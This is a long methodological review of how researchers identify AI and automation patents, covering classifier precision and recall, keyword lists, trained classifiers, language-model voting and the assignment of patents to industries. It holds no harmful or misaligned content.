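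A second review gives reason to doubt the 68 percent precision figure. Three people each read 100 documents that only the new version labelled AI, and judged 39 percent of them to be AI. Pairolero and colleagues say the two figures differ because the second sample left out documents that only the old version labelled, and because different people did the reading. The first reason cannot be right, because documents that the new version did not label don't affect its precision. Both reviews measure the same thing, but the second used 300 documents and the first used 22, so 39 percent deserves more weight.

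Measured precision also depended on the reader. The three readers' results ranged from 20 to 59 percent on samples drawn in the same way, and only one person read each document, so there is no way to tell who followed the definition most closely. If the true figure is about 39 percent, about 430,000 of the 1.1 million documents that only the new version labels as AI are correctly labeled, and about 680,000 are false positives.

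The dataset includes the scores, so users can set their own threshold. Pairolero and colleagues show why a count needs equal precision and recall. Both sides of this equation are the number of AI patents that the classifier correctly labels:

true number of AI patents × recall = number labelled × precision

When recall is higher than precision, a classifier labels too many documents, by a factor of recall divided by precision. On the 368 documents, the old classifier's precision and recall were equal at a threshold of 35 percent. Pairolero and colleagues found that the new version labels as many documents as the old one did at 35 percent when its threshold is 81 percent for the years 2000 to 2014 and 90 percent from 2017. They suggest 86 percent as a compromise. This matches the number of documents labelled, but the two versions label different documents, and any error in the 35 percent threshold,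 which was estimated from 40 AI documents, carries over to the new one.

Dropping a weak field may help more than moving the threshold. In tests on held-out training data, the classifier for evolutionary computation had a precision of 21 percent and a recall of 27 percent. The new version adds that label to about 156,000 documents, and a single label is enough for a document to count as AI. The new version was also less precise than the old one on AI hardware, at 28 percent against 58 percent in a sample of 30 disagreements. A researcher who needs only machine learning or vision can use those labels and leave out the rest.

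### Why a precision of 97 percent does not settle the matter

Fang and colleagues report 40.5 percent precision and 37.5 percent recall for the USPTO's classifier, compared with 97.0 and 91.3 percent for their own. To build theirs, they took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patents, and trained it further on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds.

The lower pair of figures is the USPTO's own result for its original 2020 classifier, measured on the 368 documents. Fang and colleagues state that the figures describe the 2020 classifier in a note to their comparison, but their introduction presents them as the performance of the dataset that the USPTO released in 2023. They call the classifier an LSTM, which could mean either version, because BERT for Patents replaced only word2vec and the 2023 version still passes its output through LSTM networks. The figures therefore do not measure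 the accuracy of the current labels, which differ from the old ones on more than a million documents.

Pairolero and colleagues give test results for the update by field, using held-out training data, but none for a random sample of all patents. Fang and colleagues incorrectly write that Pairolero and colleagues give no test results at all.

The higher pair comes from a much easier test. Fang and colleagues held out a fifth of their seeds and anti-seeds for each field, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the held-out part. The published percentages imply that, across all eight fields, it labelled 463 documents, including 449 of the 492 held-out seeds. The other 14 came from nearly 2,000 anti-seeds, a false positive rate of 0.7 percent.

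These results don't carry over to all patents, for several reasons. One is that a fifth of the test documents were AI, compared with about a ninth of the examiners' random sample. This difference matters little by itself, because with the same error rates, precision would be about 94 percent if 11 percent of documents were AI. If only 2 percent were, precision would be about 72 percent.

The choice of test documents matters far more. Seeds are patents that several classification systems agree are AI, and anti-seeds are patents with no close link to them. A test on these two groups leaves out the patents in between, which cause most of the errors, such as patents on a sensor that adjusts a motor or a lathe that predicts its own wear. The USPTO tested its original classifier on seeds and anti-seeds and on the 368 documents. The classifier labelled 95.5 percent of the seeds and 3.6 percent of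 the anti-seeds as AI, which would give a precision of 87 percent in a test set with one seed for every four anti-seeds. On the 368 documents, it had a precision of 41 percent and found 15 of the 40 AI documents.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had trained on those seeds and anti-seeds. The recreated WIPO query involved no training but shows the same pattern. It found 136 of the 216 seeds that the examiners read (63 percent), but only 10 percent of the AI documents in the random sample. A test on seeds alone would have put the share of AI patents it missed at 37 percent instead of 90 percent.

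Fang and colleagues' classifier may have a further advantage on the seed patents. PatentSBERTa was trained to predict CPC codes, and the USPTO picked the seeds largely by their codes. A high score could partly reflect an ability to identify patents with those codes rather than AI patents in general.

Finally, the two pairs of figures measure different things. The USPTO's figures measure how well its method detects whether a document contains any AI, while those of Fang and colleagues combine eight separate tests, one for each field. In practice, Fang and colleagues count a patent as AI if any of seven classifiers labels it (they drop evolutionary computation, where the model found none of the six seeds in the test). If each classifier wrongly labels 0.7 percent of non-AI patents and the errors fall on different patents, together they wrongly label about 5 percent. At a base rate of 11 percent,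 and with recall unchanged, precision would then be about 69 percent, even if every other condition of the test held.

None of this means that their classifier is worse than the USPTO's, and it may well be better. Fang and colleagues offer some evidence from citations. They split United States patents into those that both classifiers label AI, those that only one labels, and those that neither does. They then measure how strongly group A cites group B:

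R(A → B) = (share of A's citations to patents outside A that go to B) ÷ (B's share of all patents outside A)

If 30 percent of a group's outside citations go to patents that make up 10 percent of the total, R is 3. Random citation would give an R of 1. The paper averages R in both directions and finds that patents labelled only by its own classifier have stronger citation links to the patents both classifiers label than patents labelled only by the USPTO's do. The first group is also closer in vocabulary to the shared patents in every field except natural language processing.

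The citation result is fairly persuasive, since the classifier takes only text as input. The vocabulary result is less persuasive, because a classifier trained on text will naturally pick patents that use similar words. Both tests also favour a classifier that stays close to the obvious cases, which two classifiers are likely to agree on. For example, a patent on a milking machine with a learned control system may be an AI patent even if it mostly cites other milking machine patents. The tests are evidence about which classifier's extra labels are more convincing, but they don't measure precision or recall in the population.

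Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, document substantial weaknesses in widely used methods and use CPC codes to refine the training labels. Their approach draws on positive-unlabelled learning, which applies when a researcher has some certain examples of a class and a large pool that mixes the class with everything else. This suits patents, because a patent's absence from the seed set is poor evidence that it is unrelated to AI. They report that models trained on the refined labels substantially outperform existing approaches, including the USPTO's. They have released the training data and code, so others can run the same models on an independent sample.

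At a base rate of 11 percent, a random sample of 1,000 patents would include about 110 AI patents, enough to measure any method's recall to within about nine percentage points. Two people would have to read and label each patent using the same written definition, and every classifier and keyword list would then label the same 1,000. The patents would also have to stay out of the classifiers' training data, or the next version of each classifier would need a new sample.

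## Comparing keyword results with other methods

Researchers who lack a large random sample of patents read by people can still run several methods on the same patents and compare the labels. This comparison cannot show which method is right, because two methods may make the same mistake. But it covers every patent instead of a few hundred, and it shows which findings depend on the choice of method.

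### Four definitions of AI on one set of patents

Hötte and colleagues (final version online in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, December 2025) ran four methods on all patents that the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019. Two were WIPO's query and the USPTO's original classifier. For a third, they used the keyword list of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, but searched the abstract, claims and description as well as the title, and left out the two old patent classes.

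The remaining method uses a patent's citations instead of its wording. It labels a patent as AI if the patent cites at least one scientific paper in the "Computer Science; Artificial Intelligence" field of the Web of Science, a database of research literature. Software matches the references in patents to papers with 99.5 percent precision and 93 percent recall. Those rates measure how well the software identifies citations, not how well the method identifies AI patents. Only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any science, so the method cannot find AI patents among the other two-thirds.

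| | Keywords | WIPO query | Science citations | USPTO classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents labelled AI | 54,145 | 158,652 | 178,004 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990 to 1999 | 98% | 238% | 669% | 387% |
| Growth, 2000 to 2009 | 39% | 121% | 132% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010 to 2019 | 377% | 302% | 91% | 107% |
| Share in computer manufacturing | 68% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| Share in machinery and equipment | 49% | 54% | 28% | 22% |
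| Share in pharmaceuticals | 1% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

Patents are classified by their owner's industry, and one patent can count in several industries, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. In their appendix, Hötte and colleagues report 67,187 patents for the keyword search, which would make the keyword set a quarter larger but still by far the smallest. They also noticed that four of its more than 40 terms ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") are enough to find most of its patents.

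### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Only 10,062 patents have the AI label under all four methods, or 1.37 percent of the roughly 732,000 that at least one method labels. The share is this low partly because of arithmetic, so the methods disagree less than it suggests.

Hötte and colleagues compare the methods in pairs using the Jaccard similarity J, the number of patents in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets can share no more patents than the smaller one contains, and together they contain at least as many as the larger, so J cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For the keyword search and the USPTO classifier, J would be 9 percent (54,145 ÷ 595,047) even if the classifier found every keyword patent. The next table gives the limit for each pair, and its last column shows what a similarity of 10 percent would mean for the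 smaller set.

| Pair | Highest possible Jaccard similarity | Share of the smaller set that is also in the larger, if J is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and USPTO | 9% | Impossible |
| WIPO and USPTO | 27% | 43% |
| Science and USPTO | 30% | 39% |
| Keywords and science | 30% | 39% |
| Keywords and WIPO | 34% | 36% |
| WIPO and science | 89% | 19% |

In every year, all six pairs had a similarity of 20 percent or less. For the keyword search and the USPTO classifier, a low value is almost no evidence of disagreement, because the sizes of the two sets alone force it. Hötte and colleagues also suspect that the keyword set's similarity is low because the set is small. The WIPO query and the science method produce sets of almost equal size, so their similarity could have reached 89 percent. Even at 20 percent, they would share only about 56,000 patents, a third of each set. Their low similarity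 therefore reflects real disagreement, some of which comes from pharmaceutical patents, since biotechnology inventors cite a lot of science.

The 1.37 percent figure is also limited by the size of the keyword set, because the common core can't be larger than that set, which is 7.4 percent of the 732,000 patents. The core makes up 19 percent of the keyword set, so the other three methods all select about one in five keyword patents. That is far more than chance would produce. If the USPTO granted roughly five million patents in those years and each method had picked its patents at random, fewer than ten would have appeared in all four sets.

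Requiring all four methods to agree is also a strict test. The published set sizes give a range for how many patents at least two methods label. The four sets contain 985,848 labels on about 732,000 patents, so about 254,000 labels are repeats. The core patents, which all four methods label, account for 30,000 of these, three per patent. The other 224,000 are on patents that two or three methods label. Each of those patents has one or two repeats, so there are between 112,000 and 224,000 of them. Including the core, at least two methods label between 17 and 32 percent of the 732,000 patents. Only one method labels the rest, at least two-thirds of the total.

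The USPTO classifier labels the most patents, 595,047, but misses at least 35 percent of those that the other three methods label. The four methods together label about 732,000 patents, so about 137,000 lie outside the classifier's set. The other three sets together contain at most 390,801 different patents. The methods therefore differ in more than breadth, and the keyword set cannot be treated as a strict core of AI within a broader USPTO set.

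### Opposite trends and different industries

Between 2010 and 2019, the number of AI patents nearly quintupled according to the keyword search and roughly doubled according to the USPTO classifier. The difference in size between the two sets does not explain this gap, because a small set that was a representative sample of a larger one would grow at the same pace. One likely cause is that the keyword list contains the terms that became dominant in the field after the mid-2000s. The number of matching patents grows as those terms spread, whether inventors are doing something new or describing familiar work in fashionable words.

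False positives could be another cause, because they flatten a trend. In the USPTO's test, the classifier found 38 percent of the AI documents and wrongly labelled 7 percent of the others. In a hypothetical example where AI patents rise from 4,000 of 200,000 to 20,000 of 350,000, a classifier with those error rates would label about 14,600 patents in the first year and 29,600 in the last. The fivefold rise would look like a doubling, because most of the labelled patents would be non-AI patents, whose number grows only about as fast as patenting in general. If the classifier's error rates stayed about the same over time, which nobody has tested, much of its apparent slowdown is an artefact of false positives.

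Averaged over all three decades, the four methods give similar growth rates for AI patents, between 12 and 15 percent a year. All four also place IBM, Microsoft and Google among the top owners. Any of the methods will therefore do for a study that only needs to show that AI patenting grew quickly, or that it is concentrated at the top in a few technology firms. The choice of method does matter for a study that explains why AI invention sped up or slowed down in the 2010s.

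The industry shares matter most for exposure. Machinery makers have 72 AI patents for every 100 in computer manufacturing under the keyword search, but 26 under the USPTO classifier. The classifier finds about five times as many machinery patents as the keywords do (131,000 against 27,000), but nearly fourteen times as many in computing. Switching to the classifier would therefore raise count-based exposure in both industries but leave machinery much further behind computing.

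The word "robot" in the keyword list probably explains much of this. Section B of the CPC, which covers robots and machine tools, contains 31 percent of the keyword patents and 4 percent of the USPTO's. Fanuc, a maker of industrial robots, and Honda are among the ten largest owners of AI patents only under the keyword search.

Machinery makers own 54 percent of WIPO's patents, the highest share in the comparison, yet only 11 percent of WIPO's patents are in section B. So at most about a fifth of the machinery makers' patents can concern the machines in that section. The rest may be about image recognition, control or computing. The owner's industry is a poor guide to what an invention does, and an even poorer guide to who will work with it.

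Hötte and colleagues recommend choosing the method by the research question. They prefer the USPTO classifier for studying the spread of AI through the economy, science citations for studying links between research and invention, and keywords or WIPO's query for studying AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and spreads to many fields, as electricity did. The last recommendation is hard to accept in full, because they prefer the keyword set partly for scoring highest on growth and on the range of fields that cite it. A researcher who picks a set for these traits can no longer use it to test whether AI is a general-purpose technology.

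### A classifier trained on hand-labelled automation patents

The main alternative to a keyword list for automation patents is the classifier that Mann and Püttmann (2021) built for *Benign Effects of Automation*, a study of US employment. According to D'Alessandro, they labelled 560 patents by hand, trained a Bernoulli naive Bayes classifier on them, and applied it to more than five million US patents granted from 1976 to 2014.

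This kind of classifier checks which words a patent contains and ignores how often they occur. It uses the hand-labelled patents to calculate the share of automation patents and the share of other patents that contain each word. It then combines the evidence from all words as if each occurred independently of the others, which is why statisticians call it naive.

Suppose 30 percent of the training patents are automation patents, so the starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If "sensor" occurs in 40 percent of the automation patents and 10 percent of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by four. If "automatically" occurs in 60 percent of the automation patents and 15 percent of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by four again. The odds are now 6.9 to 1, or a probability of 87 percent. Missing words also change the odds. If "polymer" occurs in 5 percent of the automation patents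 and 20 percent of the others, its absence multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80 and raises the probability to 89 percent.

The classifier has an advantage over a keyword list because it uses every word, including words that nobody would have thought to list. But 560 patents are a small training set. A specialist word like "bobbin" may occur in one or two of them, or in none, which is too few to provide useful information about the word.

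Hémous and colleagues give further reasons for preferring keywords. Only a few words in each text show whether a machine replaces anyone, so a classifier needs many examples to find them. Labelling is so difficult that they doubt assistants could do it by following a set of rules. Because they borrowed their keywords, they also had less room to shape the result than someone who labels a training set.

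They also compared the two methods on 737,711 US machinery patents. The table gives percentages of all these patents.

| | Automation (Mann and Püttmann) | Not automation (Mann and Püttmann) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto95 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Not auto95 | 23.2 | 67.4 | 90.6 |
| Total | 29.8 | 70.2 | 100.0 |

The trained classifier labels about three times as many machinery patents as auto95 does. It labels 70 percent of the auto95 patents, while auto95 labels only 22 percent of the classifier's. The Jaccard similarity is 6.6 ÷ (6.6 + 2.8 + 23.2), or 20 percent. Because the sets differ in size, the similarity could be at most 9.4 ÷ 29.8, or 32 percent, even if the classifier labeled every auto95 patent.

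The methods give the same answer for 74 percent of the patents, but two methods that labelled 9.4 and 29.8 percent at random would agree on 66.4 percent. Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance used earlier for the USPTO's examiners, is therefore

kappa = (0.740 − 0.664) ÷ (1 − 0.664) = 0.23

Because the two totals differ so much, kappa could not exceed 0.39 even if the larger set contained every auto95 patent. The actual kappa is a little over half that maximum. For a rough comparison, two trained examiners who read the same documents for AI reached a kappa of 0.28.

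### Lifts, printers and robot joints

Classifier errors explain part of the disagreement. Mann and Püttmann's classifier missed 17 percent of the automation patents in its own training set, and classifiers usually do worse on new patents. Their classifier misses 30 percent of auto95 patents, but it would probably miss at least 17 percent even if all of them met Mann and Püttmann's definition of automation.

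To find where the rest comes from, Hémous and colleagues looked for the main groups on which the two methods differ most. The table shows seven of them.

| Main group | What it covers | Prevalence of automation keywords | Share that is auto95 | Share that is automation for Mann and Püttmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B66B2201 | Control systems for lifts | 0.19 | 1% | 97% |
| B66B3 | Signals and displays for lifts | 0.19 | 3% | 92% |
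| B41J5 | Character selection in typewriters and printers | 0.21 | 9% | 91% |
| B41J23 | Power drives of typewriters and printers | 0.08 | 11% | 82% |
| B25J17 | Robot joints | 0.84 | 100% | 54% |
| B25J15 | Robot grippers | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |
| D01H9 | Replacing bobbins on textile machines | 0.62 | 100% | 38% |

The 32 main groups where the trained classifier goes furthest beyond auto95 all belong to three subclasses, which cover lifts, printing machines, and the handling of sheets and thread (including the paper feeds of printers). Random errors would be scattered over many kinds of machine.

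Mann and Püttmann count an invention as automation if it is "a device that carries out a process independently of human intervention". A lift controller that decides which car should answer a call fits this definition. Hémous and colleagues look for machines that take over tasks from workers, which a better lift controller does not do, because passengers already press the buttons themselves. Each method is right by its own definition, so more training data would not resolve the disagreement.

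Lifts also show that if automation is defined as replacing workers, the technologies that count can change over time. The first automatic lifts put attendants out of work, but Hémous and colleagues write that lifts and printers no longer replace people in existing tasks. A code that qualified as automation in one decade may therefore not qualify a generation later.

Mann and Püttmann's definition of "device" also leaves out inventions that only concern parts of a machine, which explains some of the missing robot joints and grippers. Their classifier labelled 71 percent of bobbin changer patents as automation, but they then excluded certain technology fields, which reduced the share to 38 percent. Someone who compares only the final labels would wrongly attribute that drop to the classifier.

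The broader definition would give higher measured exposure than auto95 does for hotels and office buildings, which buy lifts, and for banks and insurers, which buy printers. Lifts belong in a study of how much equipment runs by itself, but not in a study of lost jobs.

An auditor can also use the cross-table to choose which patents to read, drawing, say, 100 from each cell. Suppose that readers found automation in 90 percent of the patents that both methods label, 50 percent of those that only auto95 labels, 30 percent of those that only the classifier labels, and 3 percent of the rest. The true share would then be 16.3 percent. auto95 would have a precision of 78 percent and a recall of 45 percent, while the classifier would have a precision of 43 percent and a recall of 79 percent. These numbers are made up, but it would not be surprising if auto95 had higher precision and the classifier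 had higher recall. Readers would have to go through the sample twice, once with each definition.

### Comparing patents with job descriptions

Both methods above classify patents by whether they describe automation, and identify the affected workers in a later step. Hémous and colleagues contrast them with studies by Kogan and co-authors and by Autor and co-authors, which measure how similar a patent's text is to the task descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old United States government catalogue of jobs. A patent on a welding machine will be similar to the entry for welders, so this method links inventions to occupations directly, without a keyword list or hand labelling.

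Matching patents to job descriptions also picks up too many patents, but for a different reason. A patent can resemble a job description because the machine does the job, or because it changes how people do the job, so that workers with newer skills replace existing ones. Kogan and co-authors acknowledge this. A keyword such as "automation" at least points to the machine doing the work.

### Separate classifiers for learning and for robots

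D'Alessandro (2025) separates software from robots by training two classifiers, one for "learning and symbolic systems" and one for "robotics and autonomous systems". He started from 2.4 million scientific publications and split them into four periods so that the large number of recent papers would not obscure older terms. From these he took 221 phrases and weighted each 0.5, 0.75 or 1 according to how specific it is to AI.

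The phrases select the training examples. A patent qualifies if its title and abstract contain at least one phrase of weight 1 and repeat the listed phrases often enough. If the weights of the different phrases found add up to 2 or more, the total number of occurrences must exceed the number of different phrases. If the weights add up to less than 2, it must exceed that number by at least three. One of his examples, a patent on planning the path of a self-driving car, contains "motion planning" (0.75) and "autonomous vehicle" (1), for a total weight of 1.75. The two phrases occur five times in all, so the patent just qualifies.

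He then took BERT for Patents, the language model that the USPTO also used, and trained only a final layer that turns its output into a yes or no. On the test examples, the learning classifier had a precision of 96.5 percent and a recall of 95.0 percent, and the robotics classifier had 96.4 and 93.7 percent. He warns that these scores are high largely because the examples include few borderline patents.

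Even a low error rate produces many wrong labels when a classifier is run on millions of patents. The learning classifier wrongly labelled 53 of 5,250 unrelated test patents as AI, or 1 percent. D'Alessandro then ran it on 3.6 million patent applications with a distant link to the training examples, and it labelled 171,362 of them as AI. At the same error rate, about 36,000 of those labels, or a fifth, would be wrong. The true proportion is probably higher, since these applications have some connection to AI, while he drew the unrelated test patents from documents with none.

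The two classifiers find patents from different mixes of industries. Information and communication technology dominates the learning patents, while the robotics patents are spread more evenly across that sector, machinery and transport equipment. IBM, Microsoft and Google are prominent in learning, and Fanuc, Yaskawa, Toyota, Honda and Ford in robotics and autonomous systems. A similar difference appears between the USPTO classifier and the keyword search, but here the researcher can see where the difference comes from and decide whether to combine the two groups.

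The robotics half of the study is closer to automation than the study's focus on AI suggests. Because "robot" has a weight of 1, an abstract that uses the word four times qualifies as a training example without any other listed phrase. This is true even if the robot follows a fixed program and auto95 would count it as automation.

Fang and colleagues use a separate classifier for each field of AI, and their results show how much the measured share of AI patents can depend on a single field. They label 21.2 percent of the patents granted in the United States in 2023 as AI. Planning and control is the largest field in their data, at around 14 percent of all patents. Ordinary control engineering and AI are hard to tell apart in this field, so readers have good reason to ask for results without it.

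### Language models that read a definition

The classifiers discussed so far learn a definition from examples. A large language model can instead apply a written definition to each patent. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (Ozcan, Ozgozler and Sakar, 2026) uses three such models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, to classify patents related to the public sector. The same procedure would also work for AI or automation patents.

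One study began with a keyword search for 38 terms related to local government, which found 46,375 documents. Language models then read each title and abstract and voted on whether the document was relevant. The study kept the 30,964 documents that received at least two votes. If the models' judgments are correct, the keyword search had a precision of 67 percent. The same step could filter the matches of an automation keyword list, for example by checking whether a patent that mentions "transformer" concerns a neural network or a power supply.

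The models then labeled each patent as radical or incremental and as a product, process or service. Every vote is recorded, so others can see which patents the models disagreed on. For AI or automation, these disagreements would give human readers a list of hard cases.

Voting reduces errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly labels 5 percent of non-AI patents as AI. If their errors are independent, at least two models will mislabel only 0.7 percent of these patents, and precision rises sharply. If all three mislabel the same patents, the vote still mislabels 5 percent. Ozcan and colleagues note that different models can share errors, and they have not yet compared their labels with expert coding. The rule for unclear cases also affects the results. They label a patent incremental unless two models label it radical, and a similar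 rule for AI would lower the measured share of AI patents whenever the models disagreed.

Written instructions may be most useful because a researcher can change them. The same models could label the same machinery patents twice, first using Mann and Püttmann's definition of automation and then that of Hémous and colleagues. Most of the difference between the two sets of labels would then come from the definitions. Comparing a keyword list with a trained classifier cannot separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the method as cleanly.

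### Transparency, replication and accuracy

Readers can check a keyword label by looking for the word in the patent, and an auto95 label by looking up the code and its prevalence. A naive Bayes classifier is harder to follow, but its author can still list the words with the most weight, whereas a neural network gives a score with no reason for it.

Visible rules also let readers catch bad ones. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) identifies AI patents by classification codes that follow WIPO's 2019 report, and it prints the codes. The list's augmented and mixed reality group includes G02B27/01, which covers head-up displays. A reader who does not consider a windscreen display AI can drop the code and recount. If a neural network labelled such displays as AI, the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

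Published keyword lists also stay in use for a long time. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) reprints the search terms of WIPO and another office in its appendix, seven years after WIPO's report. Reusing a list makes results comparable across studies, but it also repeats the list's gaps, and several studies may agree only because they used the same search.

Trained models can also be replicable if their makers release them. D'Alessandro has put both of his classifiers online, so anyone can reproduce the labels exactly, which a vague description of a keyword search does not allow. When a company runs a large language model on its own servers, it can change or withdraw the model, making the labels impossible to reproduce. Ozcan and colleagues' three models have downloadable weights, which avoids this problem if the researcher also keeps the exact instructions and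 settings.

In the USPTO's small test, trained classifiers were better than keyword searches at finding AI patents, but the test does not settle how precise the classifiers are. For automation patents, no independent test has compared a keyword list with a trained classifier on the same hand-read sample.

The approaches also differ less than they appear to. D'Alessandro trains his classifiers on patents selected by his keywords, and the USPTO trains its classifiers on patents selected by classification codes. A classifier can identify patents that the keywords or codes would miss, and many of the patents that D'Alessandro's models label contain none of his phrases. But if the keywords or codes leave out a whole technology, the classifier has no examples of it to learn from.

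For exposure measures, a published list applied to codes or texts is a sensible starting point, since other people will want to check and change it. A trained classifier is most useful as a second measure, especially if it uses a different definition of the technology. If a researcher needs a reliable label for each patent, for example to compare the AI patents of individual firms, the classifier should be the starting point and the list the second measure.

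## Assigning patents to industries

After labelling a patent, the researcher has to decide whether to count it towards the industry that invented the technology or the industry that uses it. Suppose a machinery maker patents a robot that fetches goods from warehouse shelves. Assigning the patent to the machinery industry would raise the measured exposure of the people who build robots, but not that of the warehouse order pickers whom the robot may replace.

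The difference between the industry that invents a machine and the industry that uses it matters because a few industries invent most of the machines. In the firm sample that Hémous and colleagues use for their wage study, machinery makers own 24 percent of the auto95 families, and makers of computers, electronics and optical goods own another 23 percent. Assigning these patents by industry of invention would therefore put nearly half of them in two industries. Sometimes the inventor and user are in the same industry. Honda has the second-largest number of auto95 families in the sample and presumably used some of these inventions in its own car plants.

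### Tracing machines to their buyers

No database records who buys each patented machine. Hémous and colleagues infer the buyers from classification codes and a table of equipment purchases.

The assignment begins with patents whose owner has a known industry. Autor, Dorn and co-authors had already matched 72 percent of the patents of domestic United States corporations to Compustat, a database of company accounts that lists each company's industry. Each matched machinery patent links its classification codes to its owner's industry, and each link counts for less when the patent has more main groups. The links add up to a weighted table of 656 subclasses (such as B65G, which includes warehouse storage) by 397 inventing industries.

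Next, Hémous and colleagues identify the customers of those industries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the United States national accounts, published a table for 1997 that shows how much 123 industries invested in each of 180 kinds of goods. They need an investment table because a robot is equipment that lasts for years, while an ordinary input-output table records the materials and parts that firms use up in production. They leave out buildings and combine the investment table with their own to link every subclass to the industries that use its machines.

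The next table follows one subclass through both steps with invented numbers.

| Industry that patents in B65G | Share of the subclass's patents | Share of its equipment that warehouses buy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Electronics | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

A patent whose only subclass is B65G would count as 0.16 of a patent for warehouses. A patent with two subclasses would count as half a patent under each. Hémous and colleagues apply these fractions to United States patents granted from 1980 to 1998 and calculate the automation share for each industry that uses the patented technology.

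In the example, the method assigns 84 percent of the warehouse robot patent to industries that would never buy such a robot. This happens because it uses the average customers of firms that patent in a subclass, rather than the customers of a particular machine. It also assigns each company to one industry, even if the company makes both kitchen appliances and factory controls. Finally, it applies 1997 purchases to the whole period, so an industry that changed its equipment during the 1980s appears to have always bought the later kind.

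### Why a share works better than a count

The log counts of automation patents and other machinery patents have a correlation of 0.99, partly because this procedure assigns both kinds of patent to industries according to their equipment purchases. An industry that buys ten times as much equipment as another gets roughly ten times as many of each.

Dividing both counts by an industry's capital purchases removes some of this effect, and the correlation drops to 0.76. It is still high because industries that buy heavily patented equipment are assigned many patents of both kinds, whatever the size of their budgets. Automation's share of machinery patents avoids the problem because it compares the two kinds of patent within the same industry.

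The share also differs from a measure of computer use. Its correlation with the growth of computer use across industries is 0.08, or −0.16 when larger industries are given more weight.

### How widely the shares differ

Shares vary much less by sector of use than by sector of invention. The figures below give more weight to industries with more workers.

| Automation share of machinery patents | Sector of use | Sector of invention |
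|---|---|---|
| Number of industries | 133 | 126 |
| Lowest | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 10th percentile | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Median | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Mean | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 90th percentile | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Highest | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 1.3 | 6.0 |

The sector-of-use shares are so similar because each one is an average over many subclasses. Write a for the share of a subclass's patents that are automation patents, and v for the fraction of an industry's machinery patents that come from that subclass. Then, summing over subclasses,

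exposure share = sum of v × a

Suppose that 40 percent of the patents in the robot subclasses are automation patents, compared with 6 percent in all other subclasses. If an industry draws 10 percent of its machinery patents from the robot subclasses, its share of automation patents is 9.4 percent. If it draws 5 percent from them, its share is 7.7 percent. Doubling the proportion of patents from the robot subclasses therefore raises the measure by less than two percentage points.

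Under the formula, two industries with the same v for every subclass must have exactly the same share, whatever the labels are. The industries at the top and bottom of the list are examples.

| Highest shares | | Lowest shares | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car services and repair shops | 11.0% | Bowling alleys, billiard and pool parlours | 4.2% |
| Household appliances, radio and TV | 10.6% | Meat products | 4.6% |
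| Water supply and irrigation | 9.8% | Dairy products | 4.6% |
| Iron and steel foundries | 9.6% | Canned and preserved fruit and vegetables | 4.6% |
| Tobacco manufactures | 9.3% | Grain mill products | 4.6% |
| Miscellaneous plastic products | 9.3% | Bakery products | 4.6% |

Hémous and colleagues explain that some small sectors share a value because they map to the same subclasses. The detail is probably lost in the investment table, which has 123 buying industries that Hémous and colleagues spread over 932 finer ones. A single column for food manufacturing would give bakeries and dairies the same purchases, so the data can't show whether bakeries automated more than dairies. The 133 industries form only 112 groups with separate values. Hémous and colleagues cluster their standard errors by these groups so that five food industries aren't treated as five independent observations.

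The top of the list is less plausible, because car repair shops rank above foundries even though few mechanics worked beside robots in the 1980s and 1990s. Repair shops may rank high because they buy their tools from industries that also patent a lot of factory automation, and so are assigned some of the patents on machines they never use. To check such a result, a researcher can list the subclasses that contribute most to the industry's share and consider whether the industry plausibly buys those machines.

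### Matching patent text to industry descriptions

Lybbert and Zolas (2014), in *Getting patents and economic data to speak to each other*, search patents for keywords taken from official industry descriptions. They turn the matches into probabilities that link each IPC code to each industry. Their method, called "Algorithmic Links with Probabilities", does not use company records or purchase tables.

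Goldschlag, Lybbert and Zolas (2016), in *An 'Algorithmic Links with Probabilities' Crosswalk for USPC and CPC Patent Classifications*, extended a method of linking patent classes to industries so that it covers the CPC and the old United States classes. For every industry, they compiled search terms with software, added synonyms, checked the terms by hand and wrote "not" terms to rule out false matches. A patent matches an industry if its abstract contains at least one of the search terms and none of the "not" terms, and it can match several industries.

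Raw match counts would favour technologies that appear across many industries, so the method multiplies the technology's share of the industry's matches by the industry's share of the technology's matches. The table applies this to bakeries, using invented counts and only two subclasses.

| Subclass | Matches with bakery terms | Matches with all industries | Weight from raw counts | Adjusted weight |
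|---|---|---|---|---|
| A21C (dough machines) | 800 | 1,000 | 44% | 86% |
| B65B (packing machines) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 56% | 14% |

The method then sets weights below 2 percent to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The adjustment helps identify what is distinctive about baking, but it can give a misleading measure of exposure. A packing machine may replace more bakery workers than a dough mixer does, even though packing machines are also widely used in other industries.

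About 71 percent of United States patents matched at least one industry. The unmatched ones are most often in drugs, molecular biology, telecommunications and semiconductor devices, where the vocabulary is specialized and changes quickly while the search terms stay the same. AI keyword lists become outdated in a similar way. Failed industry matches would probably affect AI patents more than machinery patents.

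It is less clear whether these links lead to the sector that uses an invention or the sector that invented it. Goldschlag and colleagues argue that they capture use, because industry descriptions cover what establishments do, not what they research. Hémous and colleagues point out that the text can't show which one a link captures, although they found that patents on textile and paper machines went to the textile and paper industries, not to equipment makers. The 2016 version also excludes matches to service industries, so it can't assign the warehouse robot patent to warehouses.

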